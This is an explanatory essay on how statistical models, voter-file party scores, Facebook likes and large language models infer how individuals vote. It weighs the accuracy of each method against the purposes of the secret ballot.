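# Inferring how people vote from their digital traces, and what it means for the secret ballot

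## What the secret ballot protects and what it means to infer a vote

In an election with a secret ballot, nobody can learn from the voting process how a named person voted. The modern form dates from the 1850s, when the people who most wanted to know were landlords, employers and party agents, and they had little to go on beyond what they saw at the polls and what the voter told them. People now also leave digital traces, which are records of their use of phones and online services, such as the pages they liked, their posts and photographs, the websites they visited and the places their phones have been. Researchers have trained statistical models to guess political views, and sometimes votes, from these traces. Such guesses need no access to a ballot, but an employer who is fairly sure how an employee voted may not care where that confidence came from. The question is therefore what the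 secret ballot was meant to prevent, and how accurate a guess would have to be to bring it back.

### From open voting to the Australian ballot

Under open voting, a vote was a public act. *Making Voting Secret*, Hirst's 2006 history, describes the practice in colonial Australia, which followed the English pattern. The voter wrote the candidate's name and his own on paper and handed it to the returning officer, the official in charge of the poll. The officer asked him aloud whom he voted for, a clerk wrote the answer next to his name, and the crowd around the table cheered or booed. Each candidate's committee kept its own running list. Late in a close contest, the committees used these lists to fetch supporters who had not yet voted, or to delay the other side's voters, for example by setting a man's horse loose.

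Anyone who heard a vote and had power over the voter could use it against him. In the English countryside, the landowner's agent told tenants how to vote and might refuse to renew the lease of one who disobeyed. At a public meeting in Melbourne in 1851, a speaker told of a shopkeeper who had voted against his landlord's wishes in a city council election and got a week's notice to leave. Many people still defended open voting. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, thought it absurd that a rich man should have no more influence than a poor one, and even some reformers felt that an honest man ought to declare his opinions openly.

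American voters also voted at first by voice or show of hands. By the middle of the nineteenth century most used written ballots, but these did little for privacy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals* (2024) explains. The parties printed their own tickets, usually in recognisable colours, and voters cast them in full view. Where a state required one colour of paper, parties used different shades.

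The legislature of Victoria voted for secrecy in December 1855 without a clear idea of how to achieve it. Leaving voters' names off the ballot papers would have hidden their votes but let people drop in extra papers. Henry Chapman, a lawyer, proposed that the government print an official ballot paper with every candidate's name on it. The voter collected one, went alone into a compartment, struck out the names he did not want, folded the paper and dropped it into a box in front of the returning officer. Directions on the paper forbade him to take it out of the polling booth. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)* dates the governor's assent to 19 March 1856, two weeks before South Australia enacted a similar law. Greece and Rome had used secret voting long before, but the uniform government paper was new. Britain adopted it in 1872, Louisville and Massachusetts in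 1888, and every American state had it by the mid-twentieth century. The Congressional Research Service notes that some White southerners who supported it saw it as a way to disenfranchise Black voters.

The new system was less secret than its name suggests. Until 1938, Victoria's officials wrote each voter's number from the electoral roll on the back of the ballot paper so that investigators could trace a fraudulent vote. South Australia left the number off. Committees still canvassed for promises and kept lists, and according to Hirst it was common knowledge who had voted for whom, which people generally did not mind. But a man could now break his promise in the voting compartment without being caught.

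### Three purposes

In a 2019 *Journal of Democracy* article, the Danish political scientist Elklit and the former Australian election official Maley identify three objectives of the secret ballot: keeping political beliefs private, making coercion harder and stopping vote buying. They conclude that secrecy cannot be measured on a single scale, which seems right because the objectives fail under different conditions.

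A voter loses privacy as soon as somebody learns a belief she wanted to keep to herself, even if nothing further happens. Coercion works through fear, so what a voter thinks her boss can find out matters at least as much as what the boss can actually find out. Under a secret ballot, a vote buyer cannot check whether he got the vote he paid for. William Nicholson, who moved the secrecy resolution in Victoria, argued that candidates would therefore stop buying food and drink for voters. But voters who had promised their support still expected the drink, and candidates still supplied it.

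Unlike most privacy rights, ballot secrecy is not something the voter is free to give up. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 25* (1996), which interprets the voting rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, calls on states to protect voters from any compulsion to disclose how they voted or intend to vote, and adds that a waiver of these rights is incompatible with the Covenant. The practical reason is that if a voter could prove her vote whenever she liked, a husband or an employer could demand that she do it, and her refusal would suggest how she voted.

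Researchers who design voting systems call the stronger requirement receipt-freeness. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), using a definition from earlier work by Benaloh and Tuinstra, calls a system receipt-free if a voter cannot prove how she voted even when she cooperates with the coercer and departs from the rules to produce a proof. A receipt is any evidence of her vote that would convince someone who has reason to doubt her word.

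### Disclosure, records and inference

A vote can become known because the voter discloses it. Most disclosures are unproven claims, so a tenant can tell a landlord whatever the landlord wants to hear. A receipt proves how someone voted, so it can be used to enforce a bargain or a threat. When paper ballots had to stay in the room, voters had no workable way to prove their votes to outsiders. *Rethinking Voter Coercion* credits this with effectively eliminating coercion, but warns that voters now routinely carry video cameras into the polling place.

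Election records can also reveal how someone voted. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) uses the term "vote revelation" for linking a choice on an anonymous ballot to a name in the voter file. This file is the list of registered voters, which is public in almost every American state and shows who voted but not for whom. The link is made through details that appear in both sets of records, such as the precinct and whether the person voted by mail. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose the same candidate, the published totals and the voter file together reveal how each of them voted. Faulty equipment can also reveal votes. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports on a software flaw in Georgia that lets people put shuffled ballot records back into the order in which the ballots were cast.

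On a long ballot, a coercer can assign each voter an unusual pattern of choices in the minor contests, then look for that pattern among the published ballots to find that person's ballot. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* treats this as a failure of receipt-freeness that traditional elections may share, and one that is hard to fix where voters rank many candidates, because officials cannot break a ranking into separate pieces.

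An observer can infer a vote without the voter's cooperation or a leak, by using evidence from outside the election to work out how the person probably voted. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, point out that people have always done this with one another, based on clothes, shopping, housing and hobbies. A company with data on millions of people can do it to strangers. The result is an inferred vote, a probability that a named person voted a certain way, and the voter may never know that anyone has computed it.

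The measures of 1856 were meant to prevent votes from being disclosed or recorded. The compartment kept onlookers away, the uniform paper made ballots look alike, and the rule against carrying the ballot out denied the voter a receipt. None of them affects what a stranger can infer from a person's browsing history. Formal definitions of secrecy are also limited to the voting system. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines ballot secrecy as a property that a voting system must offer, namely that a voter's vote "is not revealed to anyone", including election organisers. A model that never touches the voting system cannot make that system insecure, however accurate its guesses, but it could still defeat one or more of the purposes for which people wanted a secure system.

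### Orientation, party and vote

Models said to "predict how people vote" often predict political orientation or party instead of vote choice. Political orientation is a general leaning, such as liberal or conservative, which researchers usually measure by asking people to place themselves on a scale. A person's party is the one they register with, belong to or feel close to. Vote choice is the option a person marked in one contest. The three correlate, very strongly in some countries, but conservatives sometimes vote for liberal candidates, and party members sometimes dislike their party's nominee.

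An inferred vote becomes less certain with each step of the inference. Mainz and colleagues imagine a company that wants to know how a woman called Mary voted in a referendum on banning same-sex marriage. Her car suggests her party, and her party suggests her vote. If we invent numbers for this example, the model might name the right party for 90% of people, and 90% of each party's supporters might vote the party's way. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the guess about the referendum is right for 82% of people, because both steps hold in 81% of cases and both fail and cancel out in 1%. The example is also a favourable one, since the referendum has only two answers and the voter file confirms that Mary took part. With five parties on the ballot and no public record of turnout, the company could be wrong in more ways.

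Because ballots are secret, researchers can rarely check a guess about how someone voted against that person's ballot. They check it against what the person told a survey, and people forget, misreport, or say they voted when they didn't. A high score therefore normally means that a method is good at predicting the votes people report, rather than the votes they cast.

### How to read an accuracy figure

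Take a town of 1,000 voters in which 200 support party A and 800 support party B. A model is right for 80% of each party's supporters. It correctly labels 160 of A's supporters and misses 40. It also gets 640 of B's supporters right, which leaves 160 whom it wrongly labels as A. So 320 people now carry the label A, and only half of them support A. The same calculation in probabilities is

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{labelled A}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

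Only half the people in this town whom the model labels A support A, though someone who hears that the model is "80% accurate" will probably assume that 80% of them do. That would be true if the town split evenly. But only 20% of the town supports A, so a small error rate among B's many supporters produces as many false labels as true ones. If only 5% supported A, about 17% of the people labelled A would be A's supporters. Each group's share of the town before anyone looks at the evidence is the base rate. For an observer who knows nothing else about a person, it is also the prior, the probability he starts from. The posterior is the probability he should assign after seeing the label. Here the prior is 20% and the posterior is 50%, so he has learned something about the person, but the label is still as likely to be wrong as right.

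Accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, does not show any of this. The model's accuracy in the town is 80%, but calling everybody a supporter of B, without looking at any evidence, would also be 80% accurate. An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of assigning everyone to the largest group. With two groups, that baseline is 50% only if they are the same size.

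Two other measures are common in this literature because they are less likely to mislead. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups. An AUC of 0.8 means that, given one random supporter of each party, the model ranks the two correctly 80% of the time. That is an easier task than judging one person alone, and it does not mean that the model is right about 80% of people.

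The F1 score for a group is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of people given the group's label who belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the model finds. A model needs both to be high to score well. For party A, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.8, so the F1 score is 0.62. For party B, it is 0.86. Macro F1 is the plain average over the groups, here 0.74, so the small group counts as much as the large one. Random guessing between two equal groups gives about 0.5.

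| In the town of 1,000 | The model | Calling everyone B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Supporters of A found | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Supporters of B wrongly labelled A | 160 of 800 | 0 of 800 |

All of these figures describe a population, but the observer who matters for ballot secrecy usually wants to know how one person voted. An average can overstate or understate how reliably a model infers that person's vote. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time could be right 98% of the time about half the population and 62% of the time about the rest. Mainz and colleagues likewise argue that the more stereotypical a voter is, the easier it is to infer their vote. They concede, however, that even a voter who fits the profile of one party's supporters can vote for another.

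The observer would need a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of having voted for A, about 70% did. But a model that gives everyone in the town a 20% chance of supporting A is perfectly calibrated and does not distinguish A's supporters from other voters, so a useful model must also give some people probabilities close to 0 or 1. A model calibrated for one population may also not be calibrated for another. If the engineers had tuned the 80% model on an evenly split population, it would attach a probability of 80% to the label A, when the correct figure in the town would be 50%.

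The probability at which an inference counts as knowing someone's vote is a matter of convention. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider this question for election records, where 19 of 20 mail voters in a precinct might have chosen the same candidate. They set a 95% threshold for what they call probabilistic revelation, but leave open whether near-unanimity should count as revelation at all. A landlord choosing between two tenants could act on a much lower probability.

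## Predicting votes from demographics and party: American surveys and voter files

In the United States, demographics reveal less about how a person votes than most election coverage suggests. An observer can usually see a stranger's age, sex and race, and often has some idea of their income and education, so he can start to guess their vote without any digital trace. If those facts were enough to predict most votes, a list of Facebook likes could add little, and the secret ballot would have been protecting very little long before anyone owned a phone.

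Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, measured how well people's characteristics predict their votes, using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asks people about themselves and how they voted. For each presidential election from 1952 to 2020, they took the respondents who reported voting Democratic or Republican, trained a model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. Their main model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of simple questions (over 50? a college degree?) and is trained on a different random part of the data. A forest can pick up combinations of characteristics without researchers specifying them, for example if income matters in one way for white voters and in another for Black voters.

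From age, gender, race, education and income, the forests predicted 63.9% of votes correctly on average. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a separate contribution from each trait, predicted 64.5%. When Kim and Zilinsky added religion, church attendance, marital status, home ownership, work, region and whether the person lived in a city, the forests' accuracy rose to 67.4%. These figures slightly overstate how well the models work, because some of the elections were lopsided. Lyndon Johnson won about 61% of the vote in 1964, so predicting that everyone voted for him would have been nearly as accurate as the models' average. In the much closer 2020 election, the best model with basic demographics got 34% of voters wrong.

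Accuracy also has not improved over seventy years, despite claims that voters are sorting themselves into demographic camps. Education divides American voters more than it used to, but the gap by race seems to have narrowed between 2012 and 2020. The AUC for vote choice did rise, so the models now rank voters from likely Democrat to likely Republican somewhat better, but they are no better at classifying voters correctly at the 50% cutoff.

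Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, used the same surveys but scored the models' probabilities instead of their predicted labels. They counted a Republican vote as 1 and a Democratic vote as 0, and measured the typical gap between that number and the model's probability. Using basic demographics shrank the gap by only 6.9% compared with giving every voter the same probability. Using a longer list of traits and a random forest shrank it by about 18%. They also found that the link between traits and votes changes from one election to the next, so an observer cannot train a model once and keep using it.

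### Party is the hard part

Predictions become much more accurate when the model includes a person's party. The survey asks respondents to place themselves on a seven-point scale from one party to the other. When Kim and Zilinsky added that answer to the five basic traits, accuracy never exceeded 85% in elections before 1992, but since 1996 it has generally been at least 90%. Adding opinions on policy issues raised accuracy by only half a percentage point on average. The remaining survey questions, such as whether the Democratic candidate seemed honest, used to add much more, but they have added very little in recent elections.

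Part of that 90% comes from the way surveys work. People report their party and their vote in the same survey, and someone who has just voted Republican may be more likely to identify as a Republican. An outside observer without those answers has to infer party, and demographics predict party as poorly as they predict votes. Kim and Zilinsky's random forests correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans 63.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 56.2% with independents as a third category, and the models identified the exact position on the seven-point party scale for only about a quarter of people.

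Suppose a better source of evidence, perhaps a digital trace, reveals the right party for 80% of people, and 90% of people vote for their party. The calculation is the same as for Mary and the referendum:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If 90% of partisans vote for their party, a model that guesses party correctly 80% of the time will guess the vote correctly 74% of the time, as long as the two kinds of error are unrelated. Accuracy would fall to 70% if the model had guessed party correctly for everyone who defected, and rise to 90% if it had guessed wrongly for all of them, because the errors would cancel. Some cancelling seems likely, because a Democrat with the age, religion and income of a typical Republican is probably more tempted than other Democrats to vote Republican. Kim and Zilinsky's results are consistent with this. Combining their 63.4% accuracy for party with 90%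 loyalty gives about 61% for the vote, but predicting the vote directly from the same traits was 63.9% accurate. This is only a rough check, since the figures cover different years and respondents.

In this example, each extra point of accuracy about party adds 0.8 of a point to accuracy about the vote. An observer therefore gains most from evidence that reveals party, and most of the traces researchers have studied help reveal it.

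A past vote may be an even better clue. In YouGov polls reported in The Economist's *The average swing voter this year is a young Hispanic male* (2024), 83% of likely voters were sticking with the side they backed in 2020, 3% were switching, and the rest were new or undecided. Among decided voters who had voted in 2020, about 97% were backing the same side again. That probably overstates how loyal voters usually are, because the expected candidates were the same two men as in 2020 and people tend to remember their old votes as matching their current views. Even so, someone who learns how a person voted once can infer a great deal about how that person will vote next.

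### The average voter and the predictable voter

Demographics can also seem far more predictive than an average of 64% or 67% suggests. A tool that The Economist built on YouGov's surveys lets readers enter a person's traits and see how that person would probably vote. It gave one detailed profile a 97% chance of voting Democratic, a figure that philosophers have since used in an argument about the secret ballot. According to FlowingData's *Demographic effects on voting intention* (2018), the magazine's 2018 model added up the effects of each trait, so several weak predictors could cancel a strong one.

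They can also pile up. Imagine that a model knows five things about each voter, and that each of them doubles the odds in favour of one party. If all five point to the Democrats, an even chance becomes odds of 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If three point one way and two the other, the odds are only 2 to 1. Suppose also that each trait is equally likely to point either way and that the traits are unrelated to one another. The electorate then divides like this:

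| The five traits | Share of voters | Odds for the likelier party | Chance the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 6% | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Four against one | 31% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three against two | 63% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The model is right about three-quarters of the time overall. Some profiles do reach 97%, but only one voter in sixteen has one.

The preceding numbers are invented, though their average is realistic. The Economist's *The parent trap*, written during the 2024 campaign, describes a model based on 49,000 survey responses from registered voters. Religion alone predicted which of the two main candidates people preferred 62% of the time, and race alone 59%. The full model, which also used traits such as state, sexual orientation and home ownership, was right about 75% of the time. It did better than Kim and Zilinsky's longer list of traits, perhaps because the sample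 was much larger and the traits more detailed. The survey responses reflect how people intended to vote in one campaign.

The article does not give the share of voters whose choice the model could predict with 97% confidence, but the average sets an upper limit. If the probabilities are calibrated, at most 53% of voters can be at 97% or above, and only if the model does no better than chance for everybody else. The true share must be well below that, but it could easily be higher than the 6% in the table, because real voters' traits tend to go together. For example, a rural voter is more likely than a city voter to be an evangelical Christian, and both traits make a Republican vote more likely.

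Few of the groups in the article are as lopsided as the 97% profile. Donald Trump had the support of 13% of avowed atheists and 73% of Mormons and evangelicals. Among Black voters aged 70 or older, he had the support of 10% of men and 6% of women. A guess about a Black woman in her seventies is therefore much more likely to be right than one about a white Catholic of the same age, so some groups lose much more privacy than others. But the guess is wrong for members of a group who vote against its majority. An elderly Black woman who votes for Trump is well hidden from a demographic model until the observer finds other evidence about her.

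### Party scores in voter files

American campaigns have long used more than demographics to predict votes. They buy commercial voter files, in which a data firm has combined the official lists from every state and added consumer data and often a score for each person's party. Where a state registers voters by party, the firm can copy the registration. About half of American adults live in states that do not, and there the firm has to predict each person's party.

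TargetSmart, one such firm, describes its method in *Understanding modeled data*. It surveyed more than 56,000 people by phone and online, then trained a model to predict their party from their turnout history, registration where available, consumer interests and demographics. It then applied the model to more than 256 million adults. Each person gets a score from 0 to 100, the probability that they identify as a Democrat, and the firm labels people "Unaffiliated" if their score is too close to call. Vendors that work for one party often also receive survey data from allied organisations (Pew Research Center, 2018). Austria's postal service has computed party scores too, under very different laws.

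The same research centre tested files of this kind in *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave five vendors the names, addresses and other details of nearly 4,000 members of a national survey panel, then compared what each vendor had on file with the panelists' own answers. On average, the party in the file matched the panelist's answer 67% of the time. The best file was right for 76% and the worst for 59%, partly because the worst one listed a fifth of its matches as independents when only 3% said they leaned to neither party. The files were generally better at identifying Democrats than Republicans. The best one identified 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, and the researchers attributed part of the difference to the fact that a large majority of Black Americans are Democrats.

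The vendors also had to find each panelist in their files before they could score them, which was harder for young people and those who had recently moved. The most successful vendor found 79% of the panelists and the least successful found 50%. Only 22% of panelists under 30 were in all five files, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. Among those who had moved in the past year, the figure was 14%.

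A commentator in Capitol Weekly, which covers California politics, complained that Pew should have checked its survey panel against the voter file, not the reverse, since the file is more reliable in a state with good records. For turnout that is a fair point. In the panel, 12% of eligible adults said they had voted in 2016 although no vendor could find a record of it, and these people favoured Hillary Clinton by 56% to 35%. Studies that rely on reported votes therefore include some people who probably did not vote. Among panelists with a confirmed record of voting, Clinton led by 48% to 45%, close to the official 48% to 46%, which suggests that people who did vote mostly report their choice honestly, or at least that their misreports cancel out. But where a state does not register voters by party, there is no official record to check the score against, so the obvious way to check it is to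 ask people.

The same commentator mentions that in weaker files, a person's party is guessed from how the precinct voted, so neighbours in the same precinct get the same guess. Calvo and colleagues found a related problem with models fitted to county totals, which made the link between demographics and votes look much stronger than models fitted to individuals did.

The scores are still useful to a campaign. A canvasser who wants to remind Democrats to vote wastes fewer visits with a list that is right two-thirds of the time than with no list, and a mistake loses her only a few minutes. An employer who used the scores to punish Democrats would be wrong about a great many people. If 90% of partisans vote for their party, the best file's 76% accuracy on party becomes 71% accuracy on the vote. The five-file average falls from 67% to 64%, about what Kim and Zilinsky got from five demographic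 facts. These estimates treat every error as a wrong party, although some errors put a partisan among the independents. The files that Pew tested date from around the 2016 election, and vendors have had time to improve them since, but TargetSmart still warns its readers not to take its scores as predictions of votes.

### Asking a language model

An observer can describe someone to a large language model and ask how that person votes, without first running a survey or training a model. The language model's training text already includes a great deal about which sorts of people vote for which parties.

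Several studies do this, but many check only the totals. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four OpenAI models, using ten facts about each, such as age, district, income and interest in politics. For each respondent, the model gave a probability of voting at all and a probability for each party in the 2021 election. Neruda and colleagues multiplied the two, added up the results across respondents and came close to the official outcome. They do not assume that the individual predictions are accurate, and the totals cannot show that they are. All four models had training data from after the election, and a model that had memorized the national result could match the totals exactly by giving every respondent those same percentages.

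Li and Yao (2026) avoided that problem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* by choosing the 2024 American election, which took place after the model's training data ended. They also compared its predictions with individual voters' answers. They gave GPT-4.1 ten traits for each of 2,882 voters in the American National Election Studies, including race, education, income, sexual orientation and number of children, but not party. It predicted the right candidate for 61.0% of them. Logistic regression on the same traits was right for 64.8%, and predicting Harris for everyone would have been right for 53%.

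The model's mistakes looked like stereotypes. In a separate test, Li and Yao gave it imaginary voters built from census data on race, age and sex. It predicted that all the imaginary Black voters would vote for Kamala Harris, when about 83% of real Black voters did. It also gave her 98.2% of the imaginary voters in California, where she won 58.7% of the real vote. It still picked the winner in eight of the nine states tested, so a correct state result is little evidence that the model predicted individual voters correctly. Anyone who took its answers at face value would be far too confident about the groups whose votes are already the easiest to guess.

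GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might well stereotype less. But to predict votes much better, any model would probably need more information about each person than the same ten traits, because people who share all ten still vote differently. Random forests, which can capture more complex patterns than logistic regression, did no better than it on Kim and Zilinsky's basic list.

Training on real voters also helps. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) used a survey from the 2017 German election with eight possible answers, including not voting. It used a much richer list of traits than Li and Yao did, including left-right ideology and views on immigration. With most of the survey to train on, fine-tuned small language models (trained further on respondents' actual answers) did about as well as ordinary statistical classifiers, and both clearly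 beat GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Party was again the strongest predictor. Removing it hurt every method, especially the language models that had not been fine-tuned.

The language models had an advantage when data were scarce. Holtdirk and colleagues trained models only on students, who made up 6% of the sample, and then only on people from the eastern state of Thuringia, who made up 5%. Both times, the larger fine-tuned language models generally predicted the rest of the country better than the ordinary classifiers did. When the training data included only the unemployed, 2% of the sample, GPT-4o without any training did best. This advantage matters little to a campaign or data firm that can afford to survey tens of thousands of people. But it lets a landlord or local party boss without that kind of money make a rough guess that once required a polling operation.

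## Predicting party and vote from Facebook likes

Evidence of a stranger's party is the most useful kind for guessing their vote, and in the early 2010s Facebook users revealed a lot of it. They clicked "Like" for bands, brands, films and politicians, and by default anyone could see the list. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) showed in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that a fairly simple model could guess people's race, religion, sexual orientation and politics from these lists. Their data came from volunteers who took psychological tests and shared their profiles through a Facebook app called myPersonality.

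### From a table of likes to a political label

Kosinski and colleagues began with a table that had a row for each of 58,466 American users and a column for each of 55,814 things they had liked. A cell contained a 1 if the user had liked the thing and a 0 if not. The average user had 170 likes, so about three cells in a thousand contained a 1.

A regression on the raw table would need a separate weight for every column. The researchers knew the politics of only 9,752 users, so the model would have had far more weights than people to learn them from, and it could have fitted the sample by memorising its quirks. They therefore shrank the table first, using singular-value decomposition, a method that finds the patterns of likes that best summarise the differences between users:

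$$M \approx U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

Here $M$ is the table of likes. Each row of $U$ describes one user with 100 numbers, each column of $V$ lists how strongly each like belongs to one of the 100 patterns, and $\Sigma$ contains the size of each pattern. If people who like a certain country singer also tend to like hunting and pickup trucks, one pattern could cover all three, and a user who had liked only the singer would still score on it. This step doesn't use anyone's politics, so it could include all 58,466 users.

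The last step was a logistic regression, which converts a user's 100 scores, $C_1$ to $C_{100}$, into a probability:

$$P(\text{liberal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100})}}$$

The researchers used nine-tenths of the users whose politics they knew to estimate the model's weights, then tested the model on the remaining tenth. They repeated this until every tenth had been the test group once.

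The AUC for politics was 0.85. Kosinski and colleagues described this as distinguishing Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", but a case here is a pair of users, one from each group, not a single person. The labels came from a profile field where users described themselves as liberal or conservative, so the study measured political orientation rather than party or vote.

Converting an AUC to an accuracy requires assuming how the scores are distributed. If the scores of liberals and conservatives form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77% accuracy in an evenly split group. In this sample, where 65% of users were liberal, accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 65% for calling everyone liberal. If 90% of liberals and conservatives vote for the matching party, and errors in predicting orientation are unrelated to whether people do so, 77% accuracy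 on orientation becomes about 72% on the vote, which is no better than a detailed demographic model.

Some of the signal the model used may have been demographic. The same likes distinguished Black from white users with an AUC of 0.95, and men from women with an AUC of 0.93. But an observer who has never met a user may not know the user's race or gender, and with the likes would not need to find out.

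### Hello Kitty and Barack Obama

Kosinski and colleagues found that people who liked Hello Kitty on Facebook were more likely to have Democratic views. Presumably few of them liked the page to express their politics, so predicting their views from it requires inference. But the data also included Barack Obama's page, and users who like that page have more or less disclosed their politics. The AUC of 0.85 reflects both kinds of evidence.

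*What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) compared the audiences of different kinds of Facebook page, using the likes of 1,230 Americans who had been asked about their ideology in a survey. Pages about opinion leaders, partisan news, religion and identity tended to attract people of similar ideology, while pages about sports, food and music mostly did not. Musical taste can still help a model, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one, but a single like for a band or a basketball team is poor evidence of how someone votes.

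In *Parsimonious data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) used only political likes, not likes that reflect taste. They collected likes on posts by Danish parties and politicians over two years from January 2015. A survey firm asked 3,050 randomly selected people which party they would vote for and invited them to log in with Facebook, so that the researchers could match their answers to their likes. For each person, the main model used only the share of political likes that went to each of the nine parties in parliament.

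| What the model used | Right party out of nine | Right side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on background, values and issues | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| The person's latest political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All the person's political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, only people with seven or more | 70.8% | 96% |

Kristensen and colleagues compared these results with random guessing among nine parties, which would be right 11% of the time. Guessing the largest party for everyone is a harder baseline to beat. The Social Democrats won about 26% of the Danish vote in 2015, so that guess would be right for roughly a quarter of voters. Predictions from likes were still far more accurate. The right-hand column shows how much higher accuracy can be when the question is easier. Predictions from survey answers picked the right side for 80% of people but the right party for only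 36%.

Adding the survey answers to the full record of likes raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that people are choosy about which politicians they like, and that a like already reflects whatever attracts them to a party, whether that is its ideology, an issue or the candidate's personality. The sample may also have been too small for the model to benefit from so many survey variables.

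The researchers then tried a rule that needs no trained model. They took the 468 people with at least seven political likes and guessed that each would vote for the party they had liked most. This was right 64% of the time, not far below the regression's 70.8%. The method is closer to reading a declaration than to inference, because the voter has publicly attached her name to a politician's message, although such a declaration doesn't prove how she votes. Praet and colleagues also treat likes as expressive, placing them between private web browsing and sharing content with others.

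The rule was much more accurate for people who gave most of their likes to one party. In the group with at least seven likes, 153 people had given 80% or more of them to a single party, and the rule was right for 91% of these people. For the other 315, it must have been right about half the time. Kristensen and colleagues count a million Danes with seven or more political likes. If a third of them favored one party as heavily as those 153 people did, an observer could have guessed the voting intentions of some 330,000 people, about 6% of the population, with roughly 90% confidence. Party committees in colonial Victoria had to canvass door to door to compile such lists. The observer would not have needed permission, because the likes were public and the researchers needed consent only to link them to survey answers.

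### The 82.5% figure for 2016

Idan and Feigenbaum (2019) studied whether public Facebook profiles reveal how people vote. Mainz and colleagues report that the study's model was 82.5% accurate in predicting whom a person would vote for in the 2016 American presidential election. That is well above the accuracy of demographic models but below the roughly 90% that researchers reach when survey respondents state their own party.

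This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing who was in the sample and how Idan and Feigenbaum learned participants' votes, and the footnote where Mainz and colleagues report the number covers neither point. If half the sample backed Clinton and half backed Trump, the model removed about two-thirds of the errors that guessing would make. If 75% backed Clinton, as might happen in a young, urban sample, naming her for everyone would already be 75% accurate, and the model would have removed only 30% of the remaining errors. Using survey answers as the record of votes would test whether a profile predicts what people privately report. Using posts about the candidates would test the model only on people who had already announced their choice, who least need a secret ballot.

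A public profile can also include liked politicians and a field for political views, so some of the 82.5% could come from reading preferences that users openly declared. Mainz and colleagues use the figure to support a claim about inferring votes from masses of seemingly unrelated data, but on its own it is weak evidence for that claim.

### People the samples missed

Everyone in the American and Danish studies of likes had agreed to take part, and this requirement excluded many of the people who matter most for ballot secrecy. Only one in six myPersonality users had a liberal or conservative label that Kosinski and colleagues could use, so the model was tested on people willing to state their politics on a Facebook profile. These people were also young if they resembled the other volunteers, whose average age was under 26. In Denmark, 1,216 of the 3,050 people surveyed shared a Facebook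 ID, and 659 of those had both liked a political post and named one of the nine parties. Kristensen and colleagues attribute most of the unexpected losses to privacy concerns. Praet and colleagues could match likes to survey answers for 45% of the respondents who said they had a Facebook account, and those who shared their data were slightly more liberal, more politically engaged and more likely to vote.

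A person who refuses to share data with a researcher may still have a public profile, and nobody knows how well these models would work on her. She has probably endorsed fewer politicians than the volunteers, which would make her harder to predict.

Leaving out people without a clear leaning also makes the task easier. Kosinski and colleagues only had to distinguish liberals from conservatives. In the sample that Praet and colleagues used, 30% called themselves moderate and another 15% were unsure or gave no answer. These people vote too, and a model trained only on liberals and conservatives would have to classify them as one or the other.

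It is also less clear how well the method works for users with few likes. Half of the myPersonality users had 68 likes or fewer. Kosinski and colleagues found that even one random like gave a better-than-chance prediction and that each further like added less, but they tested this only on gender, age and personality, and only with people who had at least 300 likes. In the Danish results, which are more informative about politics, one political like gave the right party 44% of the time, and accuracy levelled off at around seven likes. But 77% of Danes had not liked a single political post in the two years, so the method could not predict their party.

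None of these researchers could check a prediction against a ballot. The Danish study predicted stated voting intentions, which voters could still change before an election. *Using Facebook data to predict the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Chang, Chiang and Lin, 2021) used 19 billion likes to place Facebook users on an ideological scale, and assumed that each user would vote for the nearer candidate. This method correctly gave Trump the electoral college and Clinton the popular vote. As in the Czech study of language models, however, correct totals do not show that individual guesses are right.

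Outsiders have also lost much of their access to the data. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles through an app that also collected information about its users' friends, according to the encyclopedia article *Facebook–Cambridge Analytica data scandal*. After the scandal broke in 2018, Facebook stopped academics from collecting profile data through apps unless they worked with the company. Most researchers can therefore no longer repeat the 2013 or 2017 study in the same way, and a landlord or employer would also struggle to collect likes in bulk. The restrictions do not affect what Facebook itself can compute or what a colleague can read on a profile she is allowed to see.

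### Follows and subscriptions

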